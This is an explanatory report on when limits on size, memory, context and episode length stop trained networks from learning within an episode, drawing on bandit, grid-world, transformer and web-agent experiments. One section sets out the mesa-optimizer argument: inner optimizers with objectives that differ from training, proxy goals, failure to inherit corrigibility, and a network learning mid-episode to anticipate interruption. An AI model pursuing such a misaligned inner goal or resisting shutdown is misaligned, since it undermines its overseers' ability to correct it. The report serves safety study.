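# Limits on network size, memory, context and episode length: when they stop trained networks from learning internally

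## What inner learning is, and which limits could prevent it

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs score well on some measure, and after that the weights usually stay fixed. A network trained on many related tasks can learn to use its recent inputs, such as past attempts and their results, to do better on the next attempt even with its weights fixed. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. Outer training is the ordinary process that adjusts the weights across many tasks. Inner learning is improvement within one task while the weights stay fixed. The network holds what it has learned within the task in its activations, the temporary values it computes from its inputs, or in the text in its input.

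The most familiar case is in-context learning in large language models, which can often work out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Learning this way from actions and rewards is called in-context reinforcement learning. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model, to do this. They used five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, and gave the model three attempts at each puzzle and a reward for every success. They then fixed the weights and tested the model on mazes and Mastermind, which were not in the training. By the third attempt, it did far better than the original model and matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

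For inner learning, a network needs memory to store what it has found out, enough computation to use it, and a task that lasts long enough for the learning to help. A developer might therefore hope to prevent inner learning by limiting one of these. Whether that works depends on which one is limited, and there are reasons to expect some limits to make inner learning more likely.

### A network that learns to play slot machines

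A two-armed bandit is a pair of slot machines with different, unknown chances of paying out. The player has a fixed number of pulls, and finding out which arm is better may mean pulling the worse one. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on this problem. The network had 48 recurrent units, whose activations carried information from each step to the next. At the start of each episode (one complete run at a task, here 100 pulls), the researchers reset the activations and drew a payout probability for each arm at random between 0 and 1. These probabilities stayed fixed for the whole episode. Before each pull, the network received its last action, the reward that followed, and the number of the pull. Outer training ran for 20,000 episodes and adjusted the weights to increase total reward.

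Then the researchers froze the weights and presented 300 new bandits. Their measure was cumulative regret, the expected reward that a player loses by pulling the worse arm:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of pulls, $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the better arm, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average payout of the arm that the network pulled at step $t$. Regret grows by the same expected amount with every pull if a player chooses at random, and stops growing once the player finds the better arm and keeps pulling it. The network ended with less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-written bandit algorithms, but more than the Gittins index method, which is optimal for this problem. The curves average the five best of 100 training configurations, so they show what such a network can do more than what a typical one does. When the researchers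 removed only the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance.

So the weights hold a procedure for finding the better arm, while only the activations hold which arm is better this time. The procedure can be fairly subtle. In a version with eleven arms, one arm paid little, but the size of its payout revealed which of the other ten was the jackpot. The trained network pulled the poor arm once, accepting the low payout, and then went straight to the jackpot arm.

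The inner learning procedure can differ from the outer one. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), by Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Matthew Botvinick and others, proposes that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex in the same way. One of its simulations used bandits whose odds were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. The network's inner learning rate, meaning how strongly one outcome affected its next choice, rose in the volatile stretches and was orders of magnitude larger than the outer training rate of 0.00005. The paper gives three conditions that together are enough to produce inner learning, even if nobody set out to build a learner: a recurrent network that receives its own past actions and rewards, weights adjusted by reinforcement learning, and a series of interrelated tasks.

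### Four outcomes, and a test that separates them

Outer training on many tasks can produce a general learning procedure, which improves with more examples even on tasks unlike those in training, but training can also produce narrower results. In task memorization, the weights store the answers to the training tasks, and performance does not change within a task. In task identification, the network uses its first inputs to recognize which known task it faces and then retrieves the stored answer. With a heuristic, the network follows a fixed rule of behaviour regardless of what it observes about the current task.

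*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple way to tell most of these apart. The researchers made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by applying a random projection to the pixels and shuffling which label belonged to which digit. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, read a sequence of labelled examples from one task and had to predict each label before seeing it. The researchers plotted accuracy against the number of examples seen, both on training tasks and on new ones.

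With few training tasks, the curve was flat because the network already had the answers. With more tasks, the curve rose, but only for tasks that had occurred in training. General learning appeared only in experiments with at least 8,192 training tasks, where the curve also rose on new scramblings and even on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. After training only on digits and then seeing 99 labelled clothing examples, the network classified the next one correctly 62% of the time, against 51% for ordinary gradient descent on the same examples.

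The fourth category in Kirsch and colleagues' scheme is zero-shot generalization, a rule that works immediately on new tasks. They do not use the term "heuristic". In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) observed a less successful fixed rule. They gave a recurrent network a choice between one arm that always gave zero reward and another whose reward was uncertain and negative on average. Under some training conditions, including lifetimes too short for exploration to be worthwhile, the network always chose the safe arm, even in episodes where the risky one was better.

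| Outcome | Performance on known tasks | Performance on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task memorization | High from the first example, flat | Poor, flat |
| Task identification | Rises with examples | Poor, little or no rise |
| Heuristic | Flat, at whatever level the rule earns | Flat, at whatever level the rule earns |
| General learning procedure | Rises with examples | Rises with examples |

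Both columns matter, because a rising curve on known tasks may reflect only recognition. *Unseen* is also a matter of degree. Wang and colleagues tested their networks on bandits from the same distribution as the training bandits, or from a closely related one. Networks trained on two arms whose reward probabilities summed to one did worse when the arms were independent. The bandit network does learn by the test in the table, but its learning procedure is for a family of bandits.

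Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined how a two-layer transformer predicted the next symbol in sequences that came from one of K random processes, each with its own table of transition probabilities. The network could identify which table was in use and predict from that, a strategy the paper calls memorization and this report calls task identification. This takes fewer symbols but requires the weights to hold every table. Or the network could count transitions in the sequence itself, which works for any process. The researchers compared the network's predictions with those of an ideal version of each strategy, then traced the internal connections that produced them, and found different circuits for each. They also found two thresholds in K. Below the lower one, the network never learned to count transitions from neighbouring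 symbols and came to use stored tables. Above the upper one, it appeared to keep counting indefinitely. Between the two, it generalized for a while, then switched to the stored tables with further training, so test results in this range depend on when in training the network is tested.

In language models, the distinction is called task recognition versus task learning. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) reports that small models of the time could recognize a task but could not learn a new mapping from inputs to arbitrary labels, even with more demonstrations, while large models could. The experiments covered only classification.

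### Where limits can act

A formula that Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, use for networks with memory shows where most of the limits sit:

$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$$

At each step the network $f$ takes the latest input $x_{t-1}$ and the old memory $m_{t-1}$, and returns an output $\pi_t$ and a new memory $m_t$. Parameter count limits how much outer training can store in $f$ and how complicated a procedure $f can be. The size of the state, or working memory, limits how much information from earlier inputs can reach the next output. Computation per step limits how much work $f$ can do before it must produce an output, and in particular its serial depth, the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Context length limits how many past inputs a network such as a transformer can read directly, without compressing them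 into $m$. The episode horizon is part of the training objective rather than of $f$'s computation. It limits how far ahead outer training counts reward, and therefore how much time the network has to make up for reward it gives up early to gather information.

One limit often determines another. Lin and colleagues allowed only three attempts per game because the model's context of 32,768 tokens (word fragments) could hold only about three full transcripts, so the context length fixed the horizon. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) sets the horizon less strictly, using a discount factor that determines how much reward in later attempts counts toward the present one. A larger factor encourages more exploration early on.

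A network can also get around a limit on computation per step if it keeps a state between steps and can delay its decision. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that solves a box-pushing puzzle in which a bad push can be impossible to undo. At the start of some levels, the network walked in circles. The extra steps gave it more computation before the first push that mattered, and the researchers showed that training rewarded this.

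### The 2019 argument about optimizers

Most safety interest in these limits goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. The process that trains a network is an optimizer, called the base optimizer. If the resulting network also runs such a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, however it behaves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer because it runs no search.

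When would training produce such a thing? Their toy model treats it as a question of where to spend effort. Suppose that an environment contains $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy (a rule for choosing actions). The base optimizer has $P$ bits of optimization power, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on a network that performs $x$ bits of optimization by itself in whatever situation it meets. (This $f$ is a cost, unrelated to the network $f$ above.) The remainder, $P - f(x)$, goes into tuning ready-made responses, and training has to spread it over all $N$ situations. Each situation then gets $(P - f(x))/N$ bits from training and $x$ bits from the network on the spot, so the best choice is

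$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Only the first term shrinks as $N$ grows. If $f$ is smooth and gets steeper as $x$ grows, the optimum lies where $f'(x) = N$, provided the budget is large enough to reach that point. More inner optimization helps until the next bit of it uses up $N$ bits of training. Suppose, for illustration, that $f(x) = x^2$ and the budget is $P = 100$. With one situation, the best $x$ is 0.5, and the total is 100.25 bits, barely more than the 100 bits without inner optimization. With ten situations, the best $x$ is 5, and each situation gets 12.5 bits instead of 10. With twenty, the entire budget goes into the inner optimizer, and each situation gets 10 bits instead of 5.

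Hubinger and colleagues note that a network's computing power limits how large $x$ can be, so a deliberate limit would work by lowering that maximum. In the case of ten situations, capping $x$ at 1 reduces the total from 12.5 bits to 10.9, which removes most of the incentive. They acknowledge their simplifications, the most important of which is that $f$ barely depends on $N$. This treats an optimizer as equally hard to find whatever environment it has to work in, which looks doubtful for any optimizer that relies on knowledge of its surroundings.

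The rest of their argument is qualitative, and the predicted effect depends on the limit. Greater model capacity makes mesa-optimizers more likely because training can find a wider range of algorithms. Statefulness does too, because a network that can store intermediate results does not have to finish its computation before the next output. A penalty on running time makes them less likely, since it rewards working out good rules in advance during training. Pressure for compact policies makes them more likely. A general maze-solver takes less space to write down than the list of turns through one long maze, so a base optimizer that strongly prefers short programs might find the solver even if training contained only one maze. Reducing the parameter count could therefore have either effect, because a small network can implement fewer algorithms but is also forced to use compact ones.

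Ivan Vendrov disputed the compactness step in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He replied that the argument is much weaker when programs have a fixed amount of computation and nothing selects strongly for short descriptions, which is roughly the situation of a deep network in training. Experiments on memorization complicate the idea that networks generalize because they lack the capacity to memorize. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning*, found that in a small transformer the switch to generalization depended on which of two subcircuits learned faster, and that capacity did not explain it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes a trade-off between a solution's error and its complexity. The later work of Gibson and colleagues is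 compatible with both views, since they attribute their lower threshold to a race between circuits and their upper one to a bottleneck in what the network can represent.

According to Hubinger and colleagues, a penalty on running time may make mesa-optimizers rarer, but those that do arise would be more likely to pursue an easily computed stand-in for the intended objective, because working out the real one takes time.

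The time at which a network acquires a behaviour matters for shutdown. Developers can test the weights before release, but if the network learns three hours into an episode that a certain message tends to come just before an interruption, that knowledge is in its state and was never itself checked in training. Testing can cover the procedure that generates such behaviour, but hardly everything the procedure might generate. Hubinger and colleagues point out that running a system for longer than in training, or with more memories, already changes its conditions. They add that a mesa-optimizer may fail to inherit corrigibility, the property of tolerating or assisting correction by its programmers, from an objective that would otherwise have secured it. But inner learning is easy to delete. Resetting the state erases it, as happened between bandits in the Wang experiments, unless a copy has been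 kept outside the state.

### Learning, search and goals

In 2020, Adam Scholl leaned toward calling the bandit network a mesa-optimizer. He read the Wang results as a case of a learning algorithm emerging spontaneously, since the researchers had not set out to make one, and took them as tentative evidence that training tends strongly toward mesa-optimization. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. A bandit player cannot see which arm is better, so the best policy has to depend on the history of rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies. Shah therefore argued that seeing a network track its rewards should change nobody's mind. He did not object to the word *learning*, but he thought the result was almost no evidence of search, because the experiments recorded behaviour, and a good policy behaves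 the same way whether or not its weights encode a search. Evan Hubinger agreed that the result was not new evidence, although the 2019 paper had described this line of research as the closest existing thing to producing mesa-optimizers.

Scholl's best counterexample was another experiment by Wang and colleagues. Each action usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and only one of the places gives a high reward. After a win by the unusual route, a player who simply repeats rewarded actions will repeat the last action, while a player with a model of where each action usually leads will switch. The network switched, which neuroscientists conventionally take as a sign of planning, though Wang and colleagues warned that other readings exist. Outer training could have stored "win by the unusual route, then switch" as a plain rule, because the route probabilities stayed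 the same in every episode.

Shah has the better case on the narrow question, and Ortega and colleagues explain why. They show that training on a distribution of tasks pushes a network with memory toward tracking sufficient statistics, the few quantities that summarize everything relevant in the past. For a two-armed bandit that either pays or doesn't, these are the counts of wins and losses on each arm. Updating these four counts is inner learning by any behavioural test, and it involves no comparison of candidate plans. If, as Shah argues, good performance requires inner learning when a task hides something, then inner learning should be the normal result of training on such tasks, and only a real shortage of some resource will prevent it.

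Evidence that a network searches has to come from inside it, and work on Sokoban provides some. Taufeeque and colleagues found a representation of the plan that predicted the network's moves about 50 steps ahead and causally influenced them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies the planning process and a learned value function in such a network, and concludes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. However, a Sokoban level is fully visible from the start, so there is no hidden fact about the task for the network to learn by trial and error. It searches without the kind of learning that the bandit network shows.

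Having a separate goal is also different from inner learning. Nothing in the bandit experiments suggests that the network pursued anything other than the reward it was trained on. Conversely, a network can have the wrong goal without learning anything during an episode. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, every door in the training mazes is red, and the trained agent may head for red things instead of doors. A reset would not change that goal. It would also clear the Sokoban network's current plan, but the planner and its value function are in the weights and would remain for the next level.

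## Episode length: when a network learns not to learn

A short episode horizon can make learning not worthwhile, even if the network is unchanged. Lange and Sprekeler calculated how long an episode must be for learning to be worthwhile in a very simple task. They then trained networks on episodes shorter and longer than this threshold to see whether the networks with shorter episodes would stop learning. They call the horizon the agent's lifetime, by analogy with animals, in which some behaviour is innate and some has to be learned.

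### The price of a look

Their task has a safe arm that always pays 0 and a risky arm. At the start of each episode, the environment draws the risky arm's average payout, $\mu$, from a normal distribution with mean $-1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. This average stays fixed for the lifetime of $T$ pulls, but each payout also contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. So $\sigma_p$ measures how much episodes differ from one another, and $\sigma_l$ measures how misleading one payout can be. The risky arm is usually worse than the safe one, and pulling it is the only way to find out whether it is better in a given episode.

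Suppose that a player pulls the risky arm $n$ times, forms a best estimate $\hat\mu$ of its average, and then stays with whichever arm looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls is

$$n^* = \arg\max_n \Big[ -n + (T-n)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mu \; p(\hat\mu > 0)\big] \Big]$$

The $-n$ term is the expected loss from exploring, since each pull of the risky arm yields 1 less on average than the safe arm. The player then has $T-n$ pulls left, and the expectation is the average gain on each of them. It is the risky arm's true mean reward multiplied by the probability that the player decides to keep that arm, averaged over all possible episodes. Episodes in which the player returns to the safe arm add nothing, because that arm's reward is 0.

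The size of the gain depends on how far the estimate is likely to move. It starts at $-1$ and has to rise above 0 to change the player's choice. Across episodes, the estimate after $n$ pulls follows a normal distribution around $-1$ with variance

$$s^2 = \frac{\sigma_p^4}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_l^2/n}$$

and the gain per remaining pull works out as

$$g = s\,\varphi(1/s) - \Phi(-1/s)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a given point. Exploring beats the safe arm when $(T-n)\,g$ exceeds $n$, or in other words when $T > n + n/g$.

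With $\sigma_p = 1$ and no noise, one pull of the risky arm reveals $\mu$ exactly, and $s = 1$. The risky arm is better in 15.9% of episodes, and its average reward in those is 0.525, so the expected gain is $0.159 \times 0.525 \approx 0.083$ per remaining pull. Over twelve further pulls, the gain is $12 \times 0.083 \approx 1$, which just offsets the average loss from the first. Exploring is therefore worthwhile only in lifetimes longer than 13. In a lifetime of 10 it loses 0.25 on average, so the best policy is never to try the risky arm, even though this means missing the better arm in nearly one episode out of six.

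Now let $\sigma_l = 1$. A single payout gets only half the weight, so the estimate is midway between $-1$ and the payout. The player therefore changes its choice only if the payout is above 1, which happens in about 8% of episodes. The gain falls to 0.025 per remaining pull, and the break-even lifetime rises to 41. The other rows of the table follow from the same formula.

| Spread between episodes, $\sigma_p$ | Noise, $\sigma_l$ | Exploratory pulls | Gain per remaining pull | Break-even lifetime |
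|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.083 | 13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.025 | 41 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.044 | 48 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.002 | 508 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.025 | 163 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.396 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 | 237 |

Halving $\sigma_p$ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the break-even lifetime by about 18, because a risky arm that beats the safe one becomes rare.

The formula behind these figures assumes that the player fixes the number of exploratory pulls in advance. With noise, a player that could reconsider after every pull would do at least as well, so the true thresholds in the noisy cases cannot be higher than these. The paper's appendix gives the variance of the estimate as $1/(1/\sigma_p^2 + n/\sigma_l^2)$, but this is the uncertainty about $\mu$ that remains after the pulls. If the formula used that expression, a single pull at $\sigma_p = \sigma_l = 1$ would never be worthwhile, however long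 the lifetime.

### What the trained networks did

Lange and Sprekeler used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks with gates that control what is kept from step to step. The networks' size and inputs were much the same as those of Wang and colleagues' bandit network. They trained networks across a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$, at several lifetimes, for 30,000 episodes each. They then tested the networks on bandits whose risky arm averaged exactly $-1$. The safe arm was always better in these tests, so they counted every pull of the risky arm as exploration.

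The networks fell into two regions with a sharp boundary. In one they explored and then chose, and in the other they took the safe arm from the start. With longer lifetimes, the boundary moved so that networks learned in noisier tasks, as the formula predicts. This division was absent early in training, when all the networks acted at random.

The researchers also looked at the activations of networks trained with a lifetime of 100. Where learning was worthwhile, the activations settled into one of two attractors (states they tended to move toward), depending on which arm was better in that episode. Where it was not, there was a single attractor, whichever arm was better. The two attractors are good evidence that the first kind of network stores what it has found out. The single attractor is weaker evidence about the second kind, because a network that never pulls the risky arm receives the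 same rewards in every episode and so gets no information about which arm is better. A stronger test would be to force that network to pull the risky arm, give it several high rewards and check whether it then switched to that arm.

Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the training run. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks there with a lifetime of 100, and the networks split into a group that explored and a group that always took the safe arm. The researchers conclude that, for some settings, outer training has several local maxima (solutions that no small change improves), and that a network's starting weights help determine which one it reaches. They therefore warn against pooling training runs. An average over the two groups would suggest moderate exploration, which hardly any of the networks showed. Their own maps of the grid do average over five runs, though.

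The formula suggests why there might be separate maxima. With $\sigma_p = 1$, $\sigma_l = 2$ and a lifetime of 200, five exploratory pulls gain 1.05 on average over the episode. A single pull loses 0.61, because one payout this noisy is almost never strong enough evidence to act on. A network that starts out always taking the safe arm would therefore get worse before it got better if it began to explore a little. Closer to the boundary, the two strategies also earn nearly the same total, so differences in reward do little to steer training toward either. Finding no inner learning in one trained network is therefore poor evidence about another, even if only the random seed differs.

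### A lifetime the network was not trained for

Lange and Sprekeler repeated the experiment in a six-by-six grid world with three hidden goals. The smallest reward was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of eleven, farther away, and neither moved during an episode. When the agent reached a goal, it received the reward and returned to the starting corner, so a goal it had already found was worth revisiting.

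Agents trained with short lifetimes kept walking straight to the small, certain reward until time ran out. Agents with longer lifetimes searched first for the medium reward and then for the large one. When too few steps remained to reach the large reward again, they switched to the small one. So the lifetime affected both whether an agent learned at all and how much it tried to find out.

The researchers then gave agents more or less time than they had been trained with. Reward per step fell as the new lifetime moved further from the training lifetime, in either direction. Agents trained with short lifetimes still went only to the small reward when they had 100 steps. The extra time made exploration worthwhile, but their fixed weights encoded a rule that did not include it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a short training horizon as a limit, because running a deployed agent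 for longer did not by itself produce inner learning. The result covers only small recurrent networks in one kind of maze, though, and agents trained with intermediate lifetimes already explored to some extent. Running those agents for longer gives them more time to use whatever they find.

### What a short horizon leaves in place

Networks on both sides of the boundary have the same architecture, memory and inputs. A short horizon removes the benefit of learning but not the capacity for it, so later training that rewards learning could still produce it. Longer episodes can make learning worthwhile, but so can less obvious changes. With $\sigma_p = \sigma_l = 1$ and a lifetime of 30, one exploratory pull loses 0.27 on average. If the noise is removed, for example by giving the agent clearer feedback, the same pull in the same lifetime gains 1.42. Adding more varied tasks to the training set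 has a similar effect. A horizon that prevents learning on one set of tasks may therefore stop preventing it after a change that nobody thought was relevant.

Lange and Sprekeler mention that the same effect is a problem for robotics. A robot that must adapt quickly to avoid damaging itself should be trained with a short horizon, but this biases it toward fixed rules that explore too little to find the best behaviour.

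The calculation also assumes that exploring means giving up some expected reward. If the risky arm's reward averaged 0, an exploratory pull would lose nothing on average, and learning would be worthwhile even in a lifetime of two pulls. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) tested a similar case. Its bandits had one arm with a known, fixed reward and others whose rewards averaged 0 across episodes, with 100 pulls per episode. When the fixed reward was 0, recurrent networks trained in the same way as Lange and Sprekeler's learned to explore and did well. When it was 0.5, four out of five networks pulled only that arm and earned exactly 50, while Thompson sampling, a hand-written bandit algorithm that explores, earned 123.

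In this second case, the lifetime was long enough, but the networks still did not learn. Norman and Clune argue that a new network cannot yet return reliably to a good arm after finding one, so looking for better arms lowers its total reward and training pushes it toward the certain reward. It then never gets the experience that would teach it to use what it discovers. In a more complicated maze, networks trained this way learned to spin on the spot, which avoided both the rewards and the penalties. The researchers solved the problem by training one policy only to explore and another only to exploit, then combining them. On the same bandits with the same 100 pulls, this earned 128. Lange and Sprekeler had encountered a milder form of the problem, and found it crucial to give their networks a bonus for random choices early in training and withdraw it gradually. A network may therefore fail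 to learn because learning would not increase its total reward, or because training got stuck, in which case a better training method removes the obstacle without changing the horizon.

In much in-context learning, the network gives up nothing to get its examples, because they are in the prompt whatever it does. Noise and variety still matter there, as Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) found with small four-layer transformers in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. In one of their tasks, the network saw ten points from a sine wave and had to predict another. The researchers varied the noise in the points and how much the wave changed from one training step to the next. They then gave the network examples that contradicted the current training task and checked whether its prediction followed the examples or the task. When the wave kept changing and the examples were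 reliable, the network followed the examples. When the wave hardly changed, the network relied on its weights, and the switch to doing so was sharp as the task became completely fixed.

One result from a second task, with labelled handwritten characters, did not fit this pattern. Networks kept using the labels in the prompt even when these never changed during training, as long as they were always correct. Copying a label from the prompt is easy to learn, while memorizing labels for 1,623 characters is slow. When the researchers cut the number of characters to 100, in a version with nearly stable labels, the network first used memorized labels and later switched to those in the prompt. Which strategy appears first therefore depends on how hard each one is to learn, a factor that Lange and Sprekeler's formula does not include.

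### Language models and longer tasks

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) came closest to repeating the bandit experiment with a language model, in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on three-armed bandits whose payouts changed after a random number of rounds. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect knowledge of the arms, the model scored 0.704 when the payouts lasted 30 rounds on average, 0.325 when they lasted three, and 0.043, indistinguishable from chance, when they changed after every round. These scores alone cannot show that exploration disappeared, which is how the paper interprets them, because any learner scores less when it has less time to use what it knows. Thompson sampling, which learns by design whatever the horizon, fell from 0.614 to $-0.066$ over the same range. Lange and Sprekeler's count of exploratory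 pulls is therefore a better measure.

Rentschler and Roberts also trained the model to value only the current round's reward, and it still explored about as well as before in the bandit task. They suggest that the model's estimates of each arm vary when it has seen little, so it tries different arms without any incentive to. They say this explanation is empirical and has no established theory behind it. In a grid world, where a reward takes several moves to reach, the same change lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

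The trade-off between early losses and later gains is easier to see in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, whose agents had up to three attempts at each game of Minesweeper. An agent trained on single attempts won 52.0% of games at the first attempt and 55.1% within three. An agent whose training credited earlier attempts for success in later ones won only 44.1% at the first attempt but 74.4% within three. Lin and colleagues likewise found that, after failing, models trained across attempts visited more new places than models trained on single attempts.

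Step limits have affected web agents much as they did agents in the grid world. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained agents based on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to do tasks on websites, with fixed limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. The agent limited to 5 steps improved quickly and then got worse. It often stopped early even in tests that allowed much longer attempts. The training method kept only successful attempts, so the short limit had excluded every success that needed a long search.

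Training with a long limit from the start did not produce good explorers either. On WebVoyager, a collection of tasks on real websites, an agent trained with a fixed limit of 30 steps succeeded 45.2% of the time, down from 55.8% before training. An agent trained with a limit of 10 steps reached 59.1%. The 30-step agent had started clicking aimlessly, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of telling which of many actions had led to a success. When they raised the limit in stages from 10 to 30, the success rate reached 64.8%. This agent's attempts grew shorter at first, then longer as the limit rose, with more searching and backtracking. When looking for a recipe, for example, it initially stuck with the first one it found even if that recipe did not meet the user's conditions, but later in training it went back to the list and tried others.

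Other groups have reported the same trouble with long limits. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), starting with many turns led to repetitive reasoning and eventually made training collapse. In *Long-MDR* (2026), a research agent with a fixed limit of 75 turns deteriorated after a reasonable start. Both projects now begin with a short limit and extend it. Lange and Sprekeler similarly raised the discount factor from 0.4 to 0.999 during training in their bandit experiments, so the networks at first gave little weight to rewards beyond the next few pulls. Starting with a short horizon can thus help produce an agent that explores well, and a short horizon hinders exploration only if it stays short.

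Extra steps help less when an agent has already finished training. *UltraHorizon* (2025) tested the model GLM-4.5 on puzzles with hidden rules, with limits of 25 to 150 steps. In one puzzle its score peaked at 125 steps and then fell, and in another it did best with 25. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, found that in training, too, success levelled off beyond a certain number of steps, which depended on the task and the agent. Their method sets the limit slightly above the length of most of the agent's recent successes, so the limit can shrink as well as grow. They expect the useful length to increase as agents become able to solve harder tasks, in which case a fixed cap that doesn't hurt one model could hold back a more capable successor.

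## Working memory: why transformers learned to learn where LSTMs did poorly

Even when an episode is long enough for inner learning to be worthwhile, the network needs somewhere to store what it learns. A two-armed bandit that either pays or doesn't requires only four counts, which fit easily into a recurrent network with 48 units. Learning to recognize pictures from labelled examples takes more memory. Kirsch and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on this kind of task, and the transformers became much better learners. They attribute this to the size of the transformer's state, which mattered more in their experiments than the number of weights. If they are right, a developer might restrict inner learning by giving networks small memories, or by using recurrence instead of attention, the transformer's mechanism for looking back at earlier inputs.

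### How one dataset becomes millions of tasks

Few image datasets exist ready-made, so Kirsch and colleagues made their tasks by scrambling a single one, usually MNIST. For task $k$, they drew a square matrix $A^{(k)}$ of random numbers and a random permutation $\rho^{(k)}$ of the ten labels, and applied them to every image $x_i$ and its label $y_i$:

$$D^{(k)} = \left\{\left(A^{(k)} x_i,\; \rho^{(k)}(y_i)\right)\right\}$$

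The matrix replaces each pixel with a random mixture of all the pixels. A person would see only noise, but images that were similar before the mixing remain roughly similar, so there is still a pattern to learn. Because of the permutation, images of the digit 3 might be labeled 7 in one task and 0 in the next. The main comparison used $2^{25}$ tasks, about 34 million, which makes memorizing them a poor option.

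In each sequence, the network receives every image together with the correct label of the previous one. Outer training minimizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N_D} \ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1},\, x_j),\; y_j\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $D_{1:j-1}$ is the examples seen so far, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Each sequence had $N_D = 100$ images. The sum includes the penalty after every number of examples from 0 to 99, so training rewards a network for improving quickly as well as for ending up accurate.

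As the number of training tasks grew, the transformers went from memorization to task identification and then, with at least 8,192 tasks, to general learning. The change to this last phase was abrupt. When the researchers trained 32 small transformers at each number of tasks, differing only in their random seeds, almost every run either clearly generalized or clearly did not. In that experiment, the first generalizing runs appeared at about 6,000 tasks, so the threshold is not fixed.

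A control experiment confirms that memory is essential. An ordinary feed-forward network received one image at a time, with no earlier examples. Larger versions could fit more training tasks, roughly in proportion to their size, but none generalized to new tasks, because a single image does not reveal which label its task assigns to it.

### The scores

The table gives accuracy on the hundredth image, after 99 examples from a task that was not in training. All three trained learners had learned only from MNIST. Guessing would score about 10%.

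| Learner | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Japanese characters | Random pairs | Photographs (CIFAR10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.70% | 62.24% | 53.39% | 100% | 19.40% |
| LSTM | 25.39% | 28.12% | 18.10% | 58.72% | 12.11% |
| VSML (recurrent, shared weights) | 79.04% | 68.49% | 54.69% | 100% | 24.09% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 70.31% | 50.78% | 37.89% | 100% | 14.84% |

The transformer did better than gradient descent on the same examples, while the LSTM was far behind both. The best learner was VSML, which is a recurrent network like the LSTM. None of these methods did well on photographs, largely because objects are hard to recognize from raw pixels. When Kirsch and colleagues preprocessed the images with a network already trained on photographs, a transformer that had learned to learn on MNIST reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR10.

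The random pairs are the simplest test of memory. Each task has ten random images with random labels, drawn repeatedly, so after 99 examples the network has usually seen each image about ten times. There is no general pattern to find. The network only has to remember ten labels, yet the LSTM got four in ten wrong.

### Counting state and counting weights

A recurrent network's state grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, $N_H$. A transformer keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every element it has read. It compares later inputs with the keys to decide which values to use. Its state therefore depends on the size of a key, $N_K$, the number of layers, $N_L$, and the length of the sequence, $N_T$:

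$$N_S^{\text{recurrent}} = O(N_H), \qquad N_S^{\text{transformer}} = O(N_K N_L N_T)$$

The LSTM in the table had 256 units. Each unit has an output and an internal cell value, so the state is 512 numbers, however many examples have gone by. The researchers' default transformer had 4 layers with 8 attention heads each, and keys and values of 32 numbers. The product in the formula is $32 \times 4 \times 100 = 12{,}800$. The $O$ notation leaves out the 8 heads and the fact that each stores both a key and a value, and with these the full count after 100 elements is

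$$2 \times 8 \times 32 \times 4 \times 100 = 204{,}800$$

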